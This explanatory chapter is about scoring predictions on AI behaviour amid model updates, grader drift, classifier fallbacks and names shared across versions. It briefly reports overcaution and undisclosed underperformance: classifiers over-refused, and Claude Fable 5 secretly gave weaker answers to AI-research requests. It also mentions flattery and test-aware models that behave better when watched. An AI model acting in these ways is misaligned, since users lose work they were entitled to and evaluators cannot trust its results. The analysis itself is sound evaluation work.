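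Suppose a forecaster had predicted that Qwen would give good answers to at least 80% of the self-interest questions. With reasoning on, both the baseline (97%) and the model trained on 75% harmful answers (95%) met that threshold. With reasoning off, the baseline still met it (88%), but the other model did not (57%). The test with reasoning on was therefore a fair way to score a prediction about the model in that setting. It would mislead only someone who took it as evidence about the weights, or about a product whose provider later reduced the default amount of reasoning.

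When Kaplan found no significant change, he reported an equivalence bound, the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the model trained on 75% harmful answers with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound was 2.9 points. For the model trained on 25% harmful answers with reasoning off, the bound was 9.2 points. Only the first result is good evidence that little had changed. A bound of nine points would be almost useless for a prediction with a 10% threshold.

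The bound of 2.9 points is a little optimistic because it does not include variation between servers. Kaplan ran the two models in that comparison on different servers, and results for an unchanged model varied by up to about three points between servers.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and nobody has reported replicating it. Kaplan tested two small models with drift he caused on purpose, not closed models or updates by providers. For most doses he trained only one model, so the exact dose at which drift began to affect the answers with reasoning on is uncertain. His questions also looked like test questions, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass them all. His results still show that a model can pass a test after its weights have changed substantially, at least in the case of one small reasoning model.

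### Drift in the grader

Sometimes a score changes because the grader changed. OpenAI acknowledged this in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for its August update of ChatGPT. The company warned that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the scores directly with those in earlier system cards.

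The scores within the card are easier to compare. On conversations about self-harm, OpenAI reported that the original GPT-5.5 Instant complied with its policies 84.4% of the time, the May version 87.5% and the June version 93.7%. If a later model scored 96% in the next card, a forecaster could not tell from the two cards whether the model had improved or the grader had become more lenient. The grading model OpenAI used for its factual accuracy tests could search the web, so changes in what it found online could also affect the score.

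Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had several sizes of the Qwen3 model and successive releases of MiniMax's models grade the same stored answers. Only the upgrade from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size reliably made the grading more accurate, so a newer grader is not necessarily better.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer graders are stricter by having old and new versions of three open-weight models mark the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma looked stricter on a small set of hand-picked proposals, but the difference mostly disappeared on a larger set. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, relevant explanation for each.

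The remedy depends on what went wrong. If every score has moved by a similar amount, a tester can correct for it. If the new grader ranks the answers differently, adjusting the old scores can't reproduce the new ones, so the tester has to mark all the answers again with one grader. If nearly every answer gets the same score, the new grader is useless for that task. To find out which problem a new grader has, Zhang and Yang suggest first having it mark a small set of known examples, which takes about 200 requests. The examples should resemble the real task, since the Mistral model that failed on research proposals could still distinguish good code from bad.

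Li's method checks for such changes continuously. The tester keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already marked and regularly sends some of them to the current grader. A change in the product cannot affect these answers, so if the gap between the grader's marks and the human marks shifts, the grader must have changed. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets part of it, at fair odds, that the grader has changed. If the grader has not changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks, so 20 can serve as the threshold for reporting a change. Li's version uses a higher threshold because it tracks several scores at once.

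When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method identified the change in all 60 runs. It was less reliable when Li gave the grader stricter instructions, which made the product appear to get worse. It correctly attributed the apparent decline to the grader in 110 of 120 runs, but in the other ten, a company relying on it could have withdrawn a good update.

### Regrading stored answers with one grader

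The usual remedy is to keep every answer and have one fixed grader mark the old and new ones together. The grader should be a dated snapshot or, better, an open-weight model that the tester can keep. It can be imperfect because, as Kaplan argues, a grader's biases cancel out in a comparison if they are the same for both versions. When his grader marked 600 answers twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise in his results came from the models being tested, so adding questions would have improved precision more than finding a better grader.

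This works better for measuring a change than for checking a threshold. If a grader catches a fraction s of the answers that contain praise and wrongly flags a fraction f of those that do not, a true rate of p produces a measured rate of:

sp + f(1 − p)

The measured difference between two versions is then (s − f)(p₂ − p₁). The false alarms cancel out, but the measured difference is smaller than the real one, and the measured rates are still wrong. When Kaplan checked his grader on medical answers known to be harmful or safe, it caught 77% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the safe ones. If a grader were equally good at spotting praise, true rates of 6% and 12% would appear as 4.6% and 9.2%. The tester would correctly conclude that praise had doubled but wrongly conclude that the second version satisfied "fewer than 10%". To settle a claim with a threshold, the tester also needs people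 to mark a sample of the answers to find the grader's error rates.

A grader's biases cancel only if it makes the same mistakes on both versions. Suppose the old model praised a plan by writing "What a brilliant idea!" and the new one praises it by treating it as certain to succeed. A grader that recognises only the first kind of praise would report an improvement that had not happened. People could find this error by marking a sample from each version by hand, but they would first have to agree on what counts as praise.

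Regrading also requires the original answers, so outsiders cannot do it from OpenAI's system card, which gives scores but not answers. OpenAI addresses this by including earlier models in the new card's tables, but warns that their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch because it uses the latest versions of those models. A forecaster who made a prediction about a model's launch version may therefore find a new score listed under the same model name but taken from a later version.

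## 2026: one name for several models, and the choice between testing the model and testing the product

By 2026 one model name could cover several models on the same day. Anthropic sent some questions asked of Claude Fable 5 to an older model, and OpenAI ran two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in different parts of ChatGPT. A forecaster could therefore give both a name and a date without specifying which model the prediction was about.

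### Who answered for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which it kept from general release. The company had considered models of this class too dangerous for the public because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. It therefore put classifiers in front of Fable 5 to screen every prompt. Fable 5 never received prompts that the classifiers flagged as risky questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

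*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that what users got instead depended on how they accessed the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on an option that retried the question with Opus 4.8.

The apps notified users of the switch, but Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. The switch could also happen partway through a long task, so each model did part of the work.

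### Limits that users could not see

For requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Anthropic at first let Fable 5 answer but deliberately made the answers less useful, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card, which described the limits as "not visible to the user", according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could therefore learn that the limits existed, but not whether they had affected a particular answer.

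Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests would have had only a 26% chance of including any affected requests. But a test of how well Fable 5 helps with AI research would have consisted largely of the requests that Anthropic was targeting. If the model scored low, the tester could not have told whether it was bad at the work or Anthropic was holding it back.

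Researchers objected within hours, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes the company's reasons for hiding them. Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly, and visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them to find out what triggers them. Hidden safeguards can also target requests more narrowly, with few false positives.

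The reversal changed the answers as well as the notice users received. Afterwards, flagged requests went openly to Opus 4.8 or, in the API, were refused with a stated reason, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. The same question about training a large model could have received a weakened answer from Fable 5 on 9 June and an answer from Opus 4.8 later that month. Some harmless questions that Fable 5 had answered properly may also have gone to Opus 4.8. A prediction about Fable 5's help with AI research could therefore have had two different results in June even if the weights never changed.

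### How evaluators counted the fallbacks

Independent evaluators had to decide what to do with questions that Fable 5 never saw. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports four different decisions:

| Evaluator | What it did | Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers as Fable 5's | 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, in first place |
| Vals AI | Published one score with fallback answers and one with refusals as failures | 93.18% or 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions |
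| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from the rest | 22.8% on those tasks, 22.0% on all tasks |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Declined to run its verified tests | None |

Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the index's component tests, made up of very hard questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and finished with 53%, the highest score up to then. If Artificial Analysis had counted refusals as failures, the score would have been between 44% and 53%, because Opus 4.8 might have answered all of the refused questions correctly or none of them. A prediction of at least 50% was right by the published count, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it was right by the stricter one.

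Vals AI scored Fable 5 with and without the fallback answers from Opus 4.8. The overall index hardly changed, at 75.14% with them and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, however, Fable 5 scored 37.6 points lower without them and dropped from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same set of answers, as the article implies, Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of all the questions after Fable 5's classifiers had stopped them, and so supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind Fable 5's second place.

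Neither score measures Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself, but together they put it between 89% and 100%. The lower limit assumes that Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, which would mean that the classifiers stopped 37.6% of the questions and Fable 5 answered the rest (55.56 / 62.38 = 89%). The upper limit assumes that Opus 4.8 made all the mistakes. A prediction that "Claude Fable 5 will answer at least 90% of GPQA Diamond correctly" was true if fallback answers counted, false if refusals counted as failures, and undecided if only the questions Fable 5 answered itself counted.

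A score on those remaining questions also isn't comparable to another model's score on the full test, because the classifiers did not remove questions at random. Vals AI reported that the classifiers blocked nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks with checkable results, dealt with this by comparing models only on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed on its own. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%.

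On the tasks that the safeguards diverted, the pass rate fell to 17.6%. The switch to Opus 4.8 is a likelier cause than task difficulty, because the diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5, which scored 24.0% on the whole test and almost the same on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. The reported figures are slightly inconsistent, though. According to the article, about 35% of tasks were refused, which would make the overall pass rate 21.0%, but the reported 22.0% implies a share of about 15%. The evaluators may have counted some tasks with a refusal as Fable 5's own.

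Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, did not want to hand over its private questions, so anyone who had predicted Fable 5's verified ARC score would have had to wait. By the time the article appeared, Anthropic had withdrawn the model.

### GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's users more often met different versions of one model than different models. GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default on 5 May 2026, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reported. OpenAI updated it later that month and again in June. In the system card for its August update, OpenAI listed the three versions separately and gave the share of answers that complied with its policies:

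| Subject of the test | Launch version | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Mental health, long simulated conversations | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% |

These tests were deliberately difficult, like those in OpenAI's 2025 addendum. The size of the changes varied widely by subject. A prediction that GPT-5.5 Instant would handle at least 75% of the gore prompts acceptably would have been false at launch and true after the first update, while the same prediction about mental health would have been true throughout. The self-harm score barely moved in May and then rose by more than 11 points in June, so a forecaster who saw how little the first update did would have had no reason to expect much from the second.

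Each version of GPT-5.5 Instant replaced the one before, so a date is usually enough to tell them apart. A date isn't enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, because ChatGPT subscribers could use two versions on the same day under that name. OpenAI introduced the model in July as the flagship of a family of three. On 6 August it gave paying users of ChatGPT's ordinary chat a new version, which *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as more reliable with facts and more focused. The July version stayed in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work, a part of ChatGPT for longer tasks such as making documents.

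OpenAI called them "July" and "August" in the system card and wrote that the new versions did not replace the old ones. It compared the two on requests for biological information that could be misused. The July version handled 91.1% of the dual-use requests safely and the August version 94.5%. On the most severe requests, the figures were 94.3% and 95.4%. OpenAI considered the versions on a par, and without error margins it is hard to conclude more than that. Still, a prediction of "at least 93% on dual-use requests" would have been false for the July version and true for the August version.

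OpenAI compared the August version's factual errors only with those of GPT-5.5 Instant, which made more than twice as many. The card has no test of flattery, so readers can't learn from it whether the two versions of Sol would praise a bad business plan equally often. A change intended to make answers more focused could easily affect that.

The cybersecurity results in the August card came from neither version, because OpenAI ran those tests on near-final checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved shortly before training ended. OpenAI did not test the August Sol for the ability to improve AI systems, because the model was about as capable as July's. Both shortcuts seem reasonable for deciding which safeguards a model needs. But a forecaster who had agreed to settle a cybersecurity prediction by the published score would have been judged on a model the public never used.

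OpenAI split the next generation's names in the same way. It introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex on 22 September, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) described them as separate from the models in ordinary chat. On 7 October OpenAI began giving chat users separate versions of both, without changing those in Work and Codex. The chat versions have their own system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). On 16 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro, which can now use several agents on parts of one task. That could change its answers a good deal even if the underlying model is the same.

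### The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October

OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT again three weeks after the model arrived there. This time the company wanted shorter answers and less "overly flattering" language, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, which quotes the release notes in French. The update reached people on the free and Go plans and those who use ChatGPT without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers kept GPT-6 Sol and got the new Luna only after they had used up their GPT-6 messages.

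The name did not change. OpenAI's index of safety reports, *Deployment safety*, lists the document on the new version as an addendum to GPT-6 Luna's system card. Even a careful forecaster could have missed the update, because at the end of October the entries for the 29th in OpenAI's general list of ChatGPT changes covered only usage allowances.

Infobae (2026) took these scores for the two versions from the addendum:

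| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Average length of answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about mental health, with more than 80 licensed experts and published it in September (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The newer Luna scored 3.05 points lower on it than the older one. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version's score. If the old score had the same standard error and the two were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.97² + 0.97²), or 1.37, and the drop would be 2.2 times that. Two identical models would differ by at least this much by chance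 about 3% of the time.

The two scores are probably not independent, because OpenAI presumably gave both versions the same conversations. A conversation that is hard for one version is likely to be hard for the other, so part of the random error cancels out in the difference between the scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the drop would be 3.1 standard errors. But OpenAI ran many tests, and some scores will fall by chance after any update. Here, though, all the health scores fell together, and the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. The update probably made Luna's health answers somewhat worse.

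The HealthBench scores fell even though OpenAI corrects them for length to offset the advantage of longer answers, which have more chances to include something that earns a point. The shorter answers may have lost some useful content along with the padding.

A forecaster who had predicted a score of at least 50 on MentalHealthBench for "GPT-6 Luna" would have been right about the first version and wrong about the second. The business-plan prediction is harder to judge. The update targeted flattery, but Infobae relays a complaint from the website Mixed that OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results on it. Free users probably got less praise for bad plans on 30 October than on 28 October. Without a test of both versions, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the rate of such praise had crossed 10% or had been below it all along.

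### The case for testing the model

A prediction often follows from a theory about how training changes a model's weights. For example, OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode suggests that a model rewarded for pleasing users will flatter them. If a classifier blocks a question and another model answers it, the answer is not evidence about the first model, however many users see it. Fable 5's 55.56% on GPQA Diamond would be a poor test of a theory about how much science the model had learned, because more than a third of the questions never reached it.

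A model's own behaviour also matters when the safeguards around it fail. To test this behaviour, OpenAI runs its safety tests without system-level safeguards. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy 91.4% of the time, down from 97.0% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI added a filter meant to keep graphic material from users. Someone who tested only ChatGPT might have seen no decline, and would then have been unprepared for what a user could get by bypassing the filter.

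Results about a fixed snapshot also stay useful longer. Two laboratories can test the same snapshot months apart and combine their results, but if they test ChatGPT, the model behind the name may have changed between the tests.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score taken without the classifiers describes a system the public can't use. This would be a serious flaw in a buyer's guide, but it matters much less for a theory of training, just as a chemist can learn from a purified substance that nobody encounters outside a laboratory. Knowing how the model behaves by itself also helps predict what users will get if the company later loosens its safeguards.

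A more practical difficulty is that outsiders often can't run the test. Only Anthropic could have put the flagged GPQA questions to Fable 5. Scoring a prediction about Fable 5's knowledge of biology would have required Anthropic to publish the result and everyone else to believe it. Outsiders can get much closer to the model on subjects that the classifiers don't flag. For example, a request for comments on a business plan is unlikely to be mistaken for a question about biological weapons.

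Even then, nobody tests weights alone, because someone has to choose a system prompt, a temperature and an amount of reasoning. OpenAI tested the August Sol's safety at its lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way, but tested its capabilities at maximum effort. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, so part of the difference between them may have come from the tools. A prediction about "the model" is a prediction about the model under stated conditions, and the forecaster's theory should explain why those conditions are the relevant ones.

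### The case for testing the product

The argument for counting server faults also applies to safeguards, because users interact with the whole system. A biologist who used Fable 5 through the API without the fallback option would have found it useless for much of her work, even though the model behind the classifier could have answered her questions.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that the two approaches can give different results. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version complied with policy in 90.1% of its messages, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the version of GPT-5.5 Instant it replaced. Yet when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in bad responses. The company said it would investigate the difference.

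The safeguards missing from the first test could explain this, but so could the simulated users, whom OpenAI had designed to be difficult. Bad responses in real conversations may also be too rare for a short trial to reveal a change. A prediction that GPT-5.6 Sol would handle self-harm worse than its predecessor was right for the simulated conversations but at best unconfirmed for real ones. For someone worried about real users, the result from real conversations matters more, provided the trial was large enough.

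Outsiders can also test a product without the company's help, because they need only an account. And the company can't answer a bad result by pointing to a better one from its own laboratory.

However, the results of a product test can go out of date because the company can retune its safeguards at any time. Anthropic changed how Fable 5 handled AI research requests within days of the launch. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped for adjustments. A score from launch week could easily have been out of date by July.

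A prediction about a product that keeps changing can still be scored against the product's behaviour on a given day, just as a forecast of rain in Paris next Tuesday is either right or wrong even if the weather changes on Wednesday. But once the product changes, the tester loses the chance to collect more answers from the old version, as happened with the 2023 versions of GPT-4.

The effect of retuning the classifiers also depends on the subject, because a score changes more when more of the questions are affected. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 answer every flagged question, and Fable 5 had done as well on them as Opus 4.8, its score with refusals counted as failures would have risen by 0.22 points on the Vals Index and 37.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The objection is therefore close to decisive for a prediction about biology questions but nearly irrelevant for one about most office work, at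 least while the classifiers only become more lenient. Stricter classifiers could block questions that nobody had considered risky.

A forecaster can try to allow for such changes by estimating how likely the company is to make them. The score then depends on knowledge of the company as well as of the model. That is useful for predicting how ChatGPT will treat its users next year, which requires both, but it adds noise to a test of a theory of training, as server faults do.

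A model can change under the same name, just as a product can. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant twice in under two months, and the changes affected people testing "the model" under that name as much as people testing ChatGPT. Testing the model has an advantage only as long as the provider offers a fixed version.

One test can often serve both purposes. Suppose a tester with a paid ChatGPT account submits a plainly bad business plan 200 times. GPT-6 Sol answers the first 140 times and praises the plan in 17 of those answers. The account then reaches its limit, and GPT-6 Luna answers the other 60 times and praises the plan twice. (These numbers are invented.) The prediction of "fewer than 10%" is true of ChatGPT as a whole, which praises the plan in 9.5% of all trials, but false of GPT-6 Sol, which praises it in 12.1% of its own.

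Both verdicts are valid, but a tester can reach both only by recording which model wrote each answer. Vals AI and Agents' Last Exam could publish separate figures because Anthropic's software reported refusals and fallbacks. In Fable 5's first days, when it had hidden limits, a tester could still have measured how much help users got with AI research, but not how much the model could give.

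## Naming the system in a prediction and setting rules for changes

A forecaster has to name the system being predicted before the test, because the same test could give different results for ChatGPT and GPT-6 Sol, and only one result can decide the score. The prediction also needs a resolution rule for declaring it true, false or void, and the rule has to cover what happens if the provider changes the system.

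### Four ways to name a target

| Target | What stays fixed | What can still change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with a file hash | The weights | Software, hardware and settings, unless the forecaster names them too | Rules out ChatGPT, Claude and other models with private weights; large models need expensive hardware |
| Dated API snapshot | The weights, if the provider keeps its word | Classifiers, routing and the serving stack | The provider can withdraw it, and the results may not apply to the app |
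| Product during stated dates | The product's name, the account type and the dates | Everything behind the name | Nobody can repeat the test afterwards |
| Rule that selects a future model | The criteria | Which model meets them, if any does | The forecaster has to predict the company's plans as well as the model's behaviour |

A file hash identifies a file by its contents. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file into a string of 64 characters, and changing even one bit produces a different string. Anyone who downloads the weights years later can calculate the hash and confirm that they have the right model, even if the developer no longer exists.

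A snapshot can be tested only while the provider offers it, and official shutdown dates are not always reliable, as GPT-4's users found. It is safest to run the test well before the shutdown date and to collect enough answers to settle any later dispute.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That protects against permanent loss, but outsiders can't use the stored weights. A forecaster who needed a retired Claude model to settle a prediction would have to persuade Anthropic to run it again, possibly on a different serving stack.

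### Selecting a model that does not exist yet

A prediction about next year's models can't include a hash or a snapshot date, so forecasters often use the expected name. In February 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus posted the question *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), and in August the answer was yes. A name was enough for that question because it concerned only an announcement. A name is much less useful for a prediction about behaviour, because the company may give it to several models or to none.

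OpenAI gave the name GPT-5.6 to three models, so the name alone doesn't identify which one a prediction is about. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. FutureSearch, a company that researches forecasting questions, reports that OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons, so a prediction about how the model would treat users could not be tested.

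A selection rule identifies the system by criteria instead of by name. It should cover at least the developer, the tier (such as the flagship or the cheapest model), the type of release and the deadline. The type of release matters because companies increasingly give a few customers access to a model first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request, and planned a general release in the following weeks. Whether the claim "OpenAI will release GPT-5.6 by 30 June" was true therefore depends on whether a limited preview counts as a release.

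A forecaster could name the system as "the most expensive model in the first new family that OpenAI makes available to all paying API customers between 1 January and 30 June 2027, in the version it serves on the first day". It helps to try such a rule on past releases. For GPT-5.6, the rule would presumably select Sol, and only once the general release began in July. The deadline prevents a forecaster from waiting for a model that happens to fit the prediction. If no model qualifies in time, the prediction is void.

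Other rules select a model by what it can do. FutureSearch's *By what date will OpenAI release a model* defines a "step change" as a model that leads on more than half of the major benchmarks for at least four weeks after release. That leaves open which benchmarks are major. The rule would also be a poor way to choose the model for a prediction about high scores, since only models that already have high scores would qualify.

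The forecaster's probability has to allow for every model that the rule might select:

P(claim) = Σᵢ P(model i is selected) × P(claim is true of model i)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI will train its next flagship model to resist flattery. The claim about the business plan has a 95% chance of being true if OpenAI does this and a 60% chance if it doesn't, so the forecast should be 81% (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81). If the claim turns out to be false, the forecaster may have misjudged the company, the model or neither.

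Metaculus's "conditional pair" format can separate the two. Forecasters give one probability for an event if some condition holds and another if it does not. Once the facts are known, the platform annuls the forecast whose condition failed and scores the other. A forecaster could separately predict whether OpenAI will announce new training against flattery and how often the model will praise bad plans in each case.

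### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint under the same name finished it in 6 of 10.

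The claim "Claude Mythos Preview will finish The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts" is false for the first checkpoint and true for the second. A forecast of 0.8 would have received a Brier score of 0.64 in April and 0.04 in May.

Those results alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better at the task. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a difference at least this large if the two were equally good. There are 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among 20 attempts. In 62,120 of them, the split between the two groups of ten is at least as uneven as three and six, so the p-value is about 0.37. An unchanged model with a true success rate of 45% would pass the "at least half" test about half the time. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, and each attempt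 could use up to 100 million tokens.

Other evidence makes it much more likely that the two checkpoints really differ. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, which the earlier one had never done. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found the newer checkpoint well ahead of the earlier one, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It concluded that some people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 had been talking about the earlier checkpoint.

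Adding a month to the name could have made the confusion worse, since "Mythos Preview, April version" could mean either of two versions. Epoch AI calls them "Early" and "April", because Anthropic gave the newer one to selected partners on 7 April. But AISI's April report apparently covers the early version, and its May report covers the newer one.

Outsiders could not have known which checkpoint Anthropic would send to AISI, but they could have specified which published result would count. The claim is false if judged by the first result AISI publishes, and true if judged by the latest result by 31 May. Epoch AI needed such a rule for its own index, and used the most recent score when OpenAI's system cards listed several for one model on the same benchmark.

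### The o3 preview and the released o3

OpenAI's o3 changed more between its preview and its release, and the difference in its scores is too large to be chance. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On the same kind of test, the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

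OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could handle images as well as text and was tuned for chat and other products. It also had less computing power for each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles but had not directly trained the released model on them. ARC Prize did not test how much each difference contributed.

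A January 2025 prediction that "o3 will solve at least 75% of the puzzles" was therefore true of the only o3 that anyone had tested but false of the o3 released later, at least at the two settings with usable results. ARC Prize counted seven missing answers from the medium setting as wrong, but the score would have been only 60% even if all seven had been right.

At the high setting, the score depends heavily on how missing answers are treated. The released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles at that setting and got about 30 of them (82%) right. Its score would be 82% if missing answers were excluded, 30% if they counted as failures, and 93% if the model had solved every missing puzzle. ARC Prize found that answers to easier puzzles tended to come back first, and it left the result off its leaderboard. Under a rule that excluded missing answers, the 75% prediction would have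 been scored as true using a sample that favoured easier puzzles.

One question-writer on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, anticipated that the released version of o3 might perform differently from the preview. The question, *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, asked whether a model would match o3's announced scores with far less computation. The writer stated that the required scores would not change if the final o3 did better or worse. Without that rule, traders could have argued after April 2025 that the required ARC score had fallen from 87.5% to 53%.

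### How forecasting platforms name models

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future could say for certain whether the event had happened. The prediction "ChatGPT will praise a plainly bad business plan in fewer than 10% of trials" fails because a clairvoyant would see ChatGPT giving different answers to different users and wouldn't know which ones to count.

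Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which is too little time to run and grade several hundred conversations. On such a platform, questions about model behaviour therefore depend on someone else publishing a result, and forecasters must accept that publisher's choice of model and settings.

In December 2024, for example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would report an AI system scoring "Medium" or higher for autonomy by the end of 2025 (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, 2024). The question specified the developer and the deadline but no model, so a new release or a change of name could not invalidate it. It did depend on OpenAI continuing to publish scores on the same scale. The question resolved yes.

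Naming a model that the public can't yet use is riskier. In January 2025, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the gap on 5 April between o3's score and the next best model's on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers. OpenAI did not release o3 until 16 April. The question, *What will be the difference between the Arena Score of o3* (2025), resolved as lower than −30, the bottom of the range. That result probably reflects how the platform treated a missing score, not what voters thought of o3. Forecasters as a group had given that outcome a 67% probability, so they seem to have earned their points mainly by predicting OpenAI's release schedule.

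In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. It avoided naming a model by asking for the best accuracy that any AI system would reach. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

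This approach suits a question about overall progress, but taking the best score from many models also rewards luck. A reader of the FRI article pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. If ten models each had an independent 10% chance of solving each problem, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of them would solve four or more and score at least 27%. The benchmark's problems also change regularly, and FRI warned that scores on later sets might be lower.

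Dates in a prediction can be ambiguous too, so forecasters should specify both when the model has to exist and when the test has to happen. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, users disagreed over whether a new model could count if someone tested it on a past competition. One user thought it could, provided the model had not seen the questions.

### Rules for changes during a test

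Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" it if the facts are clear but a key assumption has failed. In both cases, the question goes unscored. A question about GPT-6 Luna could be ambiguous if OpenAI never disclosed which model had answered, but Metaculus would be more likely to annul it if OpenAI withdrew Luna before the test. Metaculus advises question writers to say in advance what happens if an assumption fails.

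The table proposes rules for the changes that earlier cases make likely:

| Change | If the target is a product | If the target is one version of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Update during the test | Continue, and count all answers | Stop, and score the answers from before the update if there are enough |
| Rollback | Continue, and count all answers | Resume only if the provider confirms that it restored the same version and settings |
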